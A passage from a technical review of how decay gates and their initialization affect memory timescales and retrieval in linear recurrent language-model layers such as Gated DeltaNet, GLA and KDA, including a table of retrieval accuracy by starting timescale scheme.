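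Qin and colleagues ran the trained models on passages of Shakespeare and recorded the median retention factor in each layer. They found medians around 0.8 in the best models and recommend values near that. A retention of 0.8 corresponds to a timescale of only 4.5 tokens, but the median is a poor measure of how long a model can retain information. If 60% of a layer's values are 0.8 and 40% are 0.999, the median is still 0.8, but the slower channels have a timescale of 1,000 tokens.

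The recommended value also isn't a good starting value. In a simple version of the gate, a starting retention of 0.99 worked better than 0.8, although the trained medians in most layers fell below their starting values. Models that started higher also finished higher, so the trained decay reflects its starting value as well as the text, as it did in the LSTMs and S4 models.

Data-dependent gates made little difference to the loss. TNL, whose per-head decays are fixed, reached 2.552, while a per-head version of GLA that computed its decay from each token reached 2.550. Training TNL's decays lowered the loss to 2.545 and their median to about 0.8.

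### Starting timescales and what the layer learns

*DAMI* measured how closely the trained decay parameters of Gated DeltaNet follow their initial values. In a model of about 100 million parameters with the default random initialization, the correlation was 0.93 for the decay multiplier A (on a logarithmic scale) and 0.94 for the gate bias, so the heads mostly kept their order. But these correlations would not reflect a shift shared by all heads. For example, adding 2 to every gate bias would shorten the timescales by a factor of about six or seven without changing the correlation.

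The default initialization produces few slow heads. It draws A uniformly between 0 and 16, and the step size set by the bias log-uniformly between 0.001 and 0.1. With A = 8 and a step size of 0.01, the timescale is 12.5 tokens. By this calculation, only about 1.3% of heads start above 1,000 tokens, which is one or two of the model's 108 heads. The method in *DAMI* instead gives the six heads in each layer timescales of 1, 5.3, 28, 147, 776 and 4,096 tokens. It sets them using gate values from a sample of text, so they are gate-measured timescales from the start.

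| Starting timescales in Gated DeltaNet | Average retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default random start | 30.4% |
| 1 to 4,096 tokens, geometric spacing | 44.4% |
| 1 to 2,048 tokens, geometric spacing | 29.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 tokens, geometric spacing | 23.1% |
| 1 to 4,096 tokens, even spacing | 29.0% |

Because the experimenters set the starting values, this is causal evidence that those values affect what the trained model can retrieve. Slow heads alone do not explain the results, because the 1-to-1,024 version started with many more of them than the default and still did worse. The method also controls how strongly each layer's gates respond to the input. Distributing that sensitivity across the layers in other ways, with the same target timescales, lowered accuracy to between 26.9% and 32.9%. The main comparison uses only one trained model for each starting scheme, so some of these differences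 may be due to chance. On ordinary text, the new starting scheme slightly raised perplexity, from 44.4 to 45.3.

*Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* also reports gains for Gated DeltaNet on recalling values paired with keys. With a medium-sized state, geometric spacing and stretching together raised average accuracy from 67.2% to 82.1%, but the gain was only about two points with a smaller or larger state. The paper's GLA results come from a version with one fixed decay per head, so they do not show how to initialize per-channel decays.

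*Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) converts attention heads from a trained Transformer to Gated DeltaNet. It measures each head's average attention distance and sets the initial decay to match. A head that attends 49 tokens back on average would start with a retention of about 0.98, because an exponential memory with that retention has the same average distance. The match is approximate because heads with the same average can have different attention patterns. For example, a head that attends equally to the previous token and to one 97 tokens back also averages 49, but no single exponential has that shape.

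### Dividing forgetting between decay and erasure

Newer designs give models more ways to forget without decay. In Gated DeltaNet-2, Hatamizadeh and colleagues replace the single β_t with separate gates for erasing and writing, so the strength of erasure also varies by channel. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, add a second erasure step to KDA, with its own learned direction e_t:

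S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)(I − γ_t e_t e_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The layer can now remove old content from one place and write to another in the same step. Forgetting in a trained model was split among three gates, whose strengths were measured as 1 − α for decay, αβ for the correction at the current key and αγ for the separate erasure, where α is the head's average retention. Decay accounted for 35.4% of the total, the correction for 31.8% and the separate erasure for 32.8%. In heads with α of at least 0.9, the separate erasure accounted for 69.1%. The heads whose decay looks most like long-term memory are therefore the ones that depend most on the other gates to clear old content.

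Li and colleagues stress that these percentages compare gate settings, not amounts of content removed. Decay acts on all 128 rows, whereas each erasure acts in a single direction. Suppose α = 0.95, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.6. Decay then makes up only 6% of the total gate strength. But if the content were spread evenly over 128 directions, decay would remove 5% of it and the two erasures together about 0.6%, so decay would account for nearly 90% of the forgetting. Real content is not spread evenly, and learned erasures probably act on directions that hold a lot of it, so decay's true share should lie between 6% and 90%.

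In their larger models, with 25 billion parameters, the extra erasure raised the average benchmark score from 48.3 for KDA to 49.4. However, KDA kept more of its past in retrievable form, as it was better at returning old values when the researchers queried the state with the original keys.
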